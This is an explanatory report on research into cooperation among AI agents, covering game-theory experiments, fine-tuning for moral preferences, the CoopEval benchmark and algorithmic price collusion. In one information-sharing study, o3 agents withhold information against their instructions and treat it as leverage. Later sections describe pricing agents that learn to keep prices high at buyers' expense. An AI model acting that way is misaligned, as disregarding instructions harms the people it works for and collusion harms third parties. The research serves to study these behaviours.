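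Guilt worked well in the cleaning game. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group earned far more than selfish learners did. Envy didn't help, because fining an idle player doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly. One envious agent among four selfish ones was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined the others for overpicking, but the group lost huge amounts of reward to those fines.

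Part of the effect came from timing. An agent that overpicks gains immediately but loses much later, when the apples run out, and learning algorithms have trouble connecting the loss to the overpicking. Guilt or a fine follows at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. Envious agents policed Harvest effectively only if the envy signal came at the time of the overpicking. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledged that their guilty agents were "quite exploitable", because cooperation in the cleaning game depended on most of the group having the same preference.

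### Describing a character in the prompt

Developers and users can influence how a language model behaves by telling it what sort of person to be. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2023) tested this with five groups of three short prompts. The altruistic prompts included a "selfless philanthropist" and the selfish ones a "cunning strategist", while the control prompts were neutral or blank. Three versions of GPT-3.5 played six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against simple programs. They also played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. Phelps and Russell randomly varied details such as the labels of the actions, so that the results would not depend on one way of presenting the game.

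| Character | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | 67% | 44% |
| **Cooperative** | 62% | 38% |
| **Control** | 56% | 18% |
| **Selfish** | 41% | 5% |
| **Competitive** | 34% | 3% |

The averages don't show how the models treated different partners. Models with a cooperative prompt cooperated more with partners that also cooperated. With an altruistic prompt, the two older versions also cooperated less with defectors, but the newest, from November 2023, cooperated at least three-quarters of the time even with a partner that always defected. The newest version matched the selfless character in the description most closely, which made it the easiest to exploit.

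These are old models, and all were prompted to earn as much money as possible while staying in character. The experiment therefore measures how well a model plays a part, which is weaker evidence of a lasting disposition. An owner who loses money because of a generous prompt can also delete it.

### Fine-tuning on moral rewards

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the disposition no longer depends on a sentence in the prompt. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with four rewards. The table shows which action each reward favours under the standing payoffs if the agent considers only the current round.

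| Reward | If B cooperated last round | If B defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | Defect | Defect |
| **Sum of both payoffs** | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Penalty for defecting against a cooperator** | Cooperate | Either |
| **Own payoff with that penalty** | Cooperate, if the penalty exceeds 1 | Defect |

The second reward is utilitarian and corresponds to *w* = 1. The model trained on it cooperated whatever its opponent did. The penalty expresses a duty not to defect against a cooperator, and the model trained with it mostly defected after its opponent had defected. This strategy is close to tit for tat and gives the owner some protection that the utilitarian model lacks. Moral rewards could also retrain a model that had first learned to be selfish.

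Some of the learned behaviour carried over to four other games with two actions each. *MoralReason* (2025) questions how much this proves, because training was long and the new games closely resembled the old one. Tennant and colleagues also report that swapping the labels of the two actions changed the models' behaviour, so the models may have learned to favour a label, which would look moral only while that label stood for the moral action.

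A developer can train a model on examples of the right choices instead of rewarding the choices it makes. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated the best choices for a selfish agent and for a moral type that economists call *homo moralis* in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of choices. In its basic form, *homo moralis* gives weight κ to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, and weight 1 − κ to its actual payoff. With the standing payoffs, it cooperates once κ exceeds 1/2. The calculation is the same for an agent that expects its partner to mirror its choice with probability κ. But an agent that relies on similarity will defect if it learns that its partner is different, whereas *homo moralis* will still cooperate and get 0.

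*MoralReason* objects that both projects trained models on their final choices and ignored the reasoning behind them. This makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned a principle or a response that happens to fit the game.

### Written principles

AI companies also write down how they want their models to treat others. In the version of its constitution for Claude published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to treat the agents it works with much as it would treat colleagues. Claude should be courteous and assume reasonable good faith, but stay guarded and adjust to how the others behave. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. These instructions are closer to conditional cooperation, with a limit on deceit, than to a high *w*.

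OpenAI's Model Spec treats outside parties largely as a question of authority. It ranks instructions by where they come from, and text that reaches the model through a tool or a quoted document has no authority by default. If another company's agent sends an order this way, the model should treat it as information. This rule protects the owner from a hostile agent but doesn't specify whether the model should cooperate with a friendly one. Neither company gives a number for how much of its owner's payoff a model should give up for a stranger, which is what *w* measures.

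### Learning what a group approves of

A fixed preference can also fail because groups differ in what they count as cooperation. Drivers pull right for an ambulance in some countries and left in others, so wanting to help the patient doesn't tell a driver which way to pull. An agent that moves between groups has to learn each group's *norms*, the shared expectations that members uphold through approval and sanctions.

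Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, designed agents that learn norms by watching whom others punish. Agents punish by "zapping", and learning proceeds as follows:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, a public record shows the situation and whether it did so.
2. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees.
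3. An agent gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't.
4. The agent also learns from its ordinary reward, which suffers when others zap it.

Agents learn to enforce the norm from the bonus and to comply with it from the zaps they receive. In one test, players ate and planted berries of three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the players got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. Everyone gained if the group agreed on one colour, but players disagreed about which, and each would rather eat than plant.

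Groups with the classifier were more likely than ordinary learners to settle on one colour, and they earned more reward even after the losses from punishment. They zapped each other about as often as ordinary learners did, and more often in a second game, so the gain came from whom they punished. Unlike inequity aversion, the method doesn't require agents to see one another's rewards. Companies may want to keep their agents' rewards private, and people have no way to publish theirs. Sanctions are visible to everyone, and humans can use them on agents too, for example by honking at a self-driving car.

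Some groups learned a bad norm. They settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because the classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment arises while the agents are still acting almost at random. The gains also faded unless Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. They suspect that it may lose the ability to recognise an offence that no longer occurs. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the public record.

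Joel Leibo, who worked on these agents, and other colleagues applied similar ideas to language models in a 2024 theory of *appropriateness*. They argue that people often decide what to do by asking what someone like them would do in that situation, and that the answer varies with the group and the occasion. A developer who accepts this would aim for a model that follows the norms of each place where it works, rather than one set of values everywhere. The berry experiment shows the danger of this approach. If every agent in a marketplace floods the database, a model that learns norms well will conclude that flooding is normal, so it also needs some preferences that the group cannot change.

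### Exploitation and selection

Cooperative agents may not last in a market with selfish ones. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier research in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but made models easier to exploit. Suppose a share *x* of agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and they meet at random in pairs. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Cooperators then average 2*x* and defectors average 1 + 2*x*. Defectors average 1 more whatever *x* is, so if owners copy whichever agents earn more, the cooperators will disappear.

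A developer cannot prevent this by training its own agents well. Tewolde points out that designers of an open system cannot assume that every participant receives the same moral instruction, or that agents will still follow an instruction to give up payoff under stronger optimisation. Tewolde and colleagues note that prompts and fine-tuning work only where the user or the model provider wants a cooperative agent. A provider whose agents keep losing to selfish ones has a reason to stop making them cooperative.

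As with reputation, cooperators can earn more than defectors if they can tell who the defectors are. Suppose cooperators recognise each defector with probability *q*, never mistake one another for defectors, and defect against any partner they know to be a defector. They then average 2*x* + *q*(1 − *x*), while defectors average 1 + 2*x*(1 − *q*). Cooperators earn more if their share of the agents, *x*, exceeds (1 − *q*)/*q*. At *q* = 0.9, that share is one in nine. If *q* is 1/2 or less, no share is large enough. An agent with enough guilt behaves this way, as does one that follows the duty not to defect against a cooperator. Both kinds of agent need reliable information about their partners, which a marketplace may have to supply.

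Suitable rules can also protect altruistic agents. In Tewolde and colleagues' simulations, selection favoured cooperation once such rules were in place. Altruistic preferences can in turn reduce the fines that rules need to impose. If the database operator fines each flooding agent an amount *f*, an agent with weight *w* cooperates when *f* exceeds 1 − 2*w*. A selfish agent (*w* = 0) therefore cooperates only if the fine is above 1, while an agent with *w* = 0.25 cooperates if it is above 0.5. Without any fine, this mildly altruistic agent defects, so a selfish partner cannot exploit it. The operator can rely on the lower fine only if nearly all the agents have such preferences, because a selfish agent would pay it and keep flooding.

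## How language-model agents behave in cooperation tests

Fine-tuning experiments show what language models can learn about cooperation, while two studies from ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, tested how models behave as their developers release them. In one, each agent had to earn as much as it could for itself, and the researchers varied the rules. In the other, the agents had to maximise the group's revenue, and helping cost them nothing.

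### Six models told to earn points for themselves

The first study is CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the small open model Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without written reasoning. They played four social dilemmas:

- The *prisoner's dilemma* had the payoffs used throughout this report.
- In the *public goods game*, each of three players can put 1 unit into a pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. A player gets back only half of each unit it contributes, so it does better by keeping the unit.
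- In the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, both earn it. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Naming 4 against a rival's 5 earns 6 instead of 5, and the same reasoning leads both sellers down to 2.
- In the *trust game*, an investor decides whether to hand over 4 dollars to a partner who already holds 1 and will quadruple the total. At the same time, the partner decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them. Investing and sharing give each player 10, while not investing and keeping give each 4. The partner always earns more by keeping, so an investor who expects this will not invest.

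The prompts did not name the games, and they labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on. Each model stated a probability for each action, and a program then picked an action at random using those probabilities. Every possible combination of models played three times, which produced over 50,000 decisions.

Tewolde and colleagues ran each game once without extra rules and then under five versions of the mechanisms described earlier. With repetition, there was an 80 per cent chance of another round, and agents saw the last three rounds. With reputation, agents changed partners every round. The simpler version showed them what their current partner had recently done, and the fuller version also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design, and the agents voted on which one would take effect.

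In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the study's average payoffs. The last column shows the average after simulated selection among the models.

| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None added** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
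| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Reputation, simpler** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| **Reputation, fuller** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without extra rules, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, and the other models exploited it so heavily that it averaged −0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected.

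Contracts did best overall, largely because they worked much better than the other mechanisms in the three-player public goods game. One good proposal was often enough, since the agents could vote for it. In that game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. Mediation scored lower mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator.

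Contracts also moved money between the agents. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have received from full cooperation, while Claude averaged only 0.56 because it was sometimes too generous. Contracts may also be too complicated for weaker models. Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt as a check, and every mechanism except contracts solved the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen.

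A second model, GPT-5.2, sorted the models' written explanations into 15 kinds of justification. Under every mechanism, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff and by what rational opponents would do. Cooperation in CoopEval was therefore mostly a calculated response to the rules, and it provides little evidence of whether the models have a cooperative disposition.

### What the mechanisms can support in theory

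Tewolde and colleagues also proved a theorem that covers most of these mechanisms. Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that every player prefers. With mediation or contracts, the players can obtain the payoffs of the better outcome in a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing its plan at any point, even after someone else has broken the agreement. The same holds for repetition and the fuller reputation system if play is likely enough to continue after each round.

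The proof uses versions of grim trigger, in which everyone plays their part in the better outcome until someone doesn't, and then everyone returns to the original equilibrium. For contracts, the proof uses one under which each player who cooperates collects a large payment from every other player. This makes cooperating the dominant action, as the payment for flooding alone did. Each agent plans to reject any other contract and defect, so they all do best by proposing, voting for and signing this one.

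For the simpler reputation system, Tewolde and colleagues proved only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. The guarantee is equally weak when agents see only recent rounds, as in the experiments, but the experimental settings still gave the agents ample reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 immediately and then loses 1 in each of the next three rounds. Weighted by the chance of reaching those rounds, the losses total about 1.95 (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51).

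All five versions can therefore support full cooperation, and the gap between 0.227 and 0.801 reflects how well the models used them. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation.

Models unexpectedly cooperated less when they had more information about a partner's past. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler reputation system, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 when the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9, although a longer game should make a good record more valuable. The marketplace described earlier, with complete logs and standing rules, would therefore need agents that use such records better than these models did.

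### Selection among the models

Owners may switch to whichever model earns the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, in which a model's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. All six models started with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation calculated each model's average payoff *f* against the current population, multiplied the model's share by e<sup>0.1*f*</sup>, and rescaled the shares to add up to 1.

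In a prisoner's dilemma without extra rules, a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator. The ratio of defectors to cooperators therefore grows by a factor of e<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 10.5 per cent, at every step. If the groups start equal in size, defectors outnumber cooperators ten to one after 23 steps. Something similar happened in CoopEval, where selection removed GPT-4o and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021.

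Repeating the game can reverse which strategy selection favours. Suppose a share *x* of the population plays grim trigger, the rest always defect, and each round has a 0.8 chance of being followed by another. The average payoffs, with each round weighted by the chance of reaching it, are as follows.

| | Against grim trigger | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Always defect** | 1.4 | 1 |

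If a share *x* of agents play grim trigger and the rest defect, grim trigger earns 0.8 + 1.2*x* on average and defection earns 1 + 0.4*x*. Grim trigger therefore spreads if *x* is above 1/4 and disappears if it is below. In CoopEval, enough of the six models reciprocated for selection to raise cooperation to nearly 1 under repetition, mediation and contracts. In a marketplace that began with mostly defectors, defection could spread instead. Tewolde and colleagues could not simulate selection under reputation, because partners changed constantly and the payoffs did not belong to particular pairings of models.

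### Helping when it costs nothing

In a social dilemma, cooperation requires a sacrifice. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the sacrifice and tested whether agents would help simply because their instructions said to. Ten copies of the same model worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The agents started with different shares of 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures for a region. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory listed which agent held each piece.

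Agents could request information, send it and submit finished tasks as often as they liked at no cost. An agent that sent a piece of information also kept it. Agents earned 10,000 dollars for each finished task they submitted, so sending information did not change the sender's own revenue. Every agent's prompt included instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others.

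The best policy is to request missing information from every agent that holds it, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent can request information in one round and submit the task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204. OpenAI's o3 finished 34.4, or 17 per cent of that, while the smaller o3-mini finished 102.8, or 50 per cent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79 per cent.

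A little withholding can cause a large loss because each task needs four pieces. If an agent must get all four from others and each request has a 60 per cent chance of success, all four arrive at the first attempt only 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). If each request has a 90 per cent chance, they all arrive 66 per cent of the time. In the experiment, o3 answered 60 per cent of requests, but its agents could ask again or try another holder.

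Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between the models' results and their general ability, as measured by a public ranking. But with only eight models, they could have missed a fairly strong one.

### Separating unwillingness from inability

An agent might finish few tasks because others withhold information or because it does not request it. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In the first condition, a program sent all the necessary requests and the agents decided whether to answer. In the second, a program answered every request and the agents decided what to ask for. In both, the agents still had to submit their own tasks. The table shows the agents' results as a percentage of the best possible result.

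| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| **o3** | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

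Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when it only had to answer requests, so its main problem was asking for information. By contrast, o3 and GPT-5 mini could request information and submit tasks almost perfectly, but they did badly when the outcome depended on their answers. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these two models and o3-mini were unwilling to help.

The evidence is strongest for o3. Before acting in each round, the agents wrote "private thoughts", and Yadav and colleagues searched these for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the task required bargaining. The thoughts matched what the model did, although a model's written thoughts may rationalise a choice it would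 have made anyway.

The conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini. Automating its requests cut its result from 50.4 to 17.2 per cent, although only 0.1 per cent of its thoughts mentioned withholding or leverage. The share of requests it answered fell from 94.6 to 76.5 per cent, but the share of completable tasks it submitted fell further, from 95.4 to 60.7 per cent. Unwillingness to cooperate probably doesn't explain why it left its own work unsubmitted. It may have lost track of that work under so many automatic requests. The first condition therefore doesn't isolate unwillingness as cleanly as its design suggests.

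The most effective remedy differed between models. A bonus of 1,000 dollars for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output, from 34.4 to 100 tasks, which suggests that its own revenue had been affecting its choices despite its instructions. Spelling out the three steps of the best policy helped o3 less, raising its output to 62.8, but it doubled GPT-5 mini's output to 156.8, a larger gain than the bonus produced. GPT-5 mini could already request information well, so the gain may have come from the explicit instruction to answer requests.

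### Did reasoning make models selfish?

*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) both linked defection to reasoning. The second study found that reasoning models contribute less in public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues describe both studies as evidence that the training used for reasoning models makes them less cooperative.

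For more recent models, switching reasoning on or off makes little difference to how often they cooperate. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time when the game had no extra rules, whether or not it reasoned in writing first. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested two more models with and without reasoning in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 per cent of its choices without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's two rates were within one percentage point of each other. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models, so models that answer immediately may have picked up the same habits.

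### Why older models looked more cooperative

GPT-4o was also the only exception among the nine models that Kundu and colleagues tested on a prisoner's dilemma without mentioning similarity. In CoopEval, it sometimes recognised that one action was better whatever the other player did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". So at least some of its apparent kindness came from failing to act on its own analysis. Newer models follow selfish instructions more consistently, which means defecting in a one-shot dilemma.

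Instructions strongly affect whether models cooperate, and even older models could look selfish when told to earn as much as possible. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described a repeated prisoner's dilemma in neutral words, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. All five continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost always.

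Some models also cooperate without responding to incentives. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent when partners kept changing, evidently because they noticed that a new partner could not return their cooperation later. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, and a Gemma model's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent. A high cooperation rate can therefore come from a model that does not account for the incentive to defect.

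Many recent models cooperate in repeated games, and newer models don't always cooperate less than older ones. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1) and then 6.3 (GPT-5). Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8.3 per cent (version 2.0) to 28.5 (version 2.5) and then 56.8 (version 3). The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so the fall at OpenAI didn't extend to all its recent models. Upgrading an agent to the next version of the same model could therefore change how it treats partners considerably.

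Some of these differences come from the opponents. Nine of the most advanced models played only against fixed programs, such as tit for tat and always defect, while the other 16 also played against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in about 71 per cent of rounds with partners that cooperated 75 per cent of the time, but in only 31 per cent with partners that cooperated 30 per cent of the time. GPT-5 Nano cooperated about 2 per cent of the time after cooperation and 1 per cent after defection, so its partners' behaviour explains little of its low score.

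### Strategies in repeated games

Two models with similar cooperation rates can follow different strategies. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Claude Sonnet 4 defected only if it had cooperated in the last round and its partner had not. GPT-4o followed grim trigger, and Llama 3.3 followed a version of generous tit for tat. Against Claude's strategy, a permanent defector earns 5 and then 1, repeatedly, which averages the same 3 as mutual cooperation. The strategy therefore does not deter defection if the game might end, like win-stay, lose-shift in the earlier example.

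Pal and colleagues then told the models the chance that the game would end after each round, which ranged from 1 to 50 per cent. Neither Claude nor Llama changed its strategy as this chance rose. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative, as theory predicts, but no model behaved sensibly in every test.

Announcing the final round in advance tests whether a model cooperates only to keep its partner cooperating. When Pal and colleagues announced exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last one, while the other four models cooperated to the end. Those four gave up points, because defecting in the last round scores higher whatever the partner does.

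In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 began at nearly 100 per cent and still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso interprets this as cooperation that the model values for its own sake, but concedes that the model may not have reasoned backwards from the end. The drop is also roughly what one would expect from a player that reciprocates and whose opponents include many defecting programs.

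Models can also write complete strategies in advance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four recent models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into programs. The neutral strategies, which are the best evidence of the models' own tendencies, cooperated with one another in 88 to 100 per cent of moves with the standard prompt.

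Zúñiga Bolívar then put the three attitudes in a simulated population of 12 agents. Successful agents were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another agent until only one attitude remained. Starting from equal numbers, the cooperative attitude won most often for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude for the other two. The aggressive attitude did much better, winning between 52 and 77 per cent of the time, when it started with eight of the 12 agents and one move in ten went wrong at random.

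The ranking of developers changed from test to test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative populations in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, while the company's GPT-5 Mini and Nano were among the least cooperative models in Affonso's. Neither result supports a general claim about a developer's models, because the models belong to different generations and writing a strategy is a different task from choosing one move at a time.

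### Larger groups and shared resources

Reciprocity is harder in a group, because an agent that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also punishes everyone else. This may help explain why repetition scored 0.77 in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma but only 0.33 in its public goods game, although that game had just three players.

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early test of larger groups. Language models shared a resource, such as the fish in a lake, that would collapse if they took too much, and most models of that time exhausted it. According to Yadav and colleagues, agents used the resource more sustainably when asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

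Later work has studied hundreds of agents that can copy one another's strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that, in one such simulation, Willis and colleagues found that newer models produced worse results for society. This conflicts with the cooperative outcomes in Zúñiga Bolívar's own populations of 12, and it is unclear whether group size or the way strategies spread explains the difference.

Larger groups of agents can find it harder to cooperate even when their interests don't conflict. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents to 20, the best possible result rose from 204 to 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept up fairly well, going from 161 to 293. DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks than before, and the share of completed tasks that it submitted fell from 90 to 20 per cent. It apparently couldn't handle the extra messages and possible partners.

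### What the games measure

When an agent is told to maximise its own points and defects in a one-shot dilemma, this shows that it understands the game and follows instructions. It doesn't show what the agent would do for an owner who also cares about fairness or future business. The o3 agents that withheld information are more worrying because they were acting against their instructions.

In a repeated game, however, a player told to be selfish can do badly by always defecting, because this earns less than cooperation against a partner that retaliates. The models that began to defect after reading "Maximize your own number of points" may have taken the sentence as a cue to defect without working out what would earn the most. In CoopEval, models with a similar instruction mostly cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The results may differ partly because many of the CoopEval models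 reasoned in writing first, while Pal and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer.

Another difficulty is that a model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its training data and repeat a familiar answer, since the game is one of the most widely discussed in social science. Most of these studies used neutral labels for the actions, but the order of the payoffs still identifies the game. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that this is because the game is simple or appears so often in the models' training data. The much lower scores for the traveller's dilemma under repetition and reputation fit either explanation.

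Small changes to a prompt can also change a model's strategy. When Pal and colleagues replaced "several rounds" with a 1 per cent chance of the game ending after each round, Llama switched from generous tit for tat to grim trigger. Both prompts describe a long game, so the change in wording probably mattered more than the change in incentives. A cooperation rate measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with another.

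It is also unclear whether behaviour in these games predicts teamwork. Four models appear in both Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas and the information-sharing task. For three of them, the table compares how often they cooperated in the dilemmas with how often they answered automatic requests in the sharing task.

| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Requests answered in the team task |
|---|---|---|
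| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 38.5% | 86.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 28.5% | 93.8% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 6.3% | 65.0% |

Of these three, GPT-5 mini came last in both tests, but the other two swapped first and second place. GPT-4.1 mini did much worse on the team task overall than its willingness to answer requests would suggest, because it often failed to submit its work. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two tests involve different behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent has to give up some of its own payoff, while in the team task it has to answer requests and keep track of its work.

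## When cooperation between agents harms others

The tests in the previous section scored cooperation by how much the participating agents gained from it. In CoopEval's traveller's dilemma, for example, two sellers get the full score if both name the highest price, and the game has no buyers who would have to pay that price.

### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose A and B sell the same product. Cooperating now means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other. The sellers' payoffs are the usual ones, but buyers lose 3 if both prices are high. If either seller undercuts, buyers can buy at the lower price and lose nothing. Each cell shows the payoffs of A, B and the buyers, followed by the total.

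| | B keeps its price high | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its price high** | 2, 2, −3 (total 1) | 0, 3, 0 (total 3) |
| **A undercuts** | 3, 0, 0 (total 3) | 1, 1, 0 (total 2) |

If the two sellers stop undercutting each other and both keep prices high, they gain 2 between them and buyers lose 3, so the combined total for sellers and buyers falls from 2 to 1. Of the buyers' loss, 2 goes to the sellers as extra profit. The remaining 1 benefits nobody, because some people who would have bought at the lower price go without. High prices are a Pareto improvement for the two sellers, but not for the whole group when buyers are included.

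The mechanisms that help the travel agents share a database would also help these sellers. They could keep prices high through repeated dealings or a payment contract, neither of which takes account of the buyers. A cooperative disposition can also neglect the buyers. An agent that gives weight *w* to the other seller's payoff keeps its price high once *w* exceeds 1/2. If it also gives weight *w* to the buyers, then when the other seller's price is high, it values keeping its own price high at 2 − *w* and undercutting at 3, so it undercuts whatever *w* is.

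Whether an agent is cooperative therefore depends on whose interests one counts. Tewolde argues that evaluators should ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it, instead of assuming that more cooperation is safer. The travel agents' moderate use of the database benefits both owners and harms no one else. But when sellers cooperate to keep prices high, they are colluding, because their customers pay more.

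### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn to keep prices high without being told to. They used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each of the two programs could choose among 15 prices and remembered the last price each had charged. Its table had 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices.

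Each period, a program usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes chose one at random, which it did less often over time. It then moved the estimate for the price it had charged part of the way towards the profit it had just earned plus 0.95 times the highest estimate for the next period. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no information about the market.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. They measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a single owner of both firms would earn. The programs averaged between 0.7 and 0.9, which corresponds to 1.7 to 1.9 each in the sellers' game. When they reduced the weight on future profit from 0.95 to 0.35, the score fell to 0.16, as one would expect if the threat of later retaliation held prices up. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other cut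 its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices.

This may not happen in real markets, for two practical reasons. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or roughly 19 months if they changed prices every minute. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also reports little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

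Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question whether the threat of punishment explains the high prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and again found high prices. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs. But when one was forced to raise its price, the other still lowered its own in 960 pairs, although punishing a price increase has no obvious use in deterring undercutting. In 914 pairs, the programs would return to the same pattern of prices from any starting point, so their return after a price cut is weak evidence of a punishment strategy.

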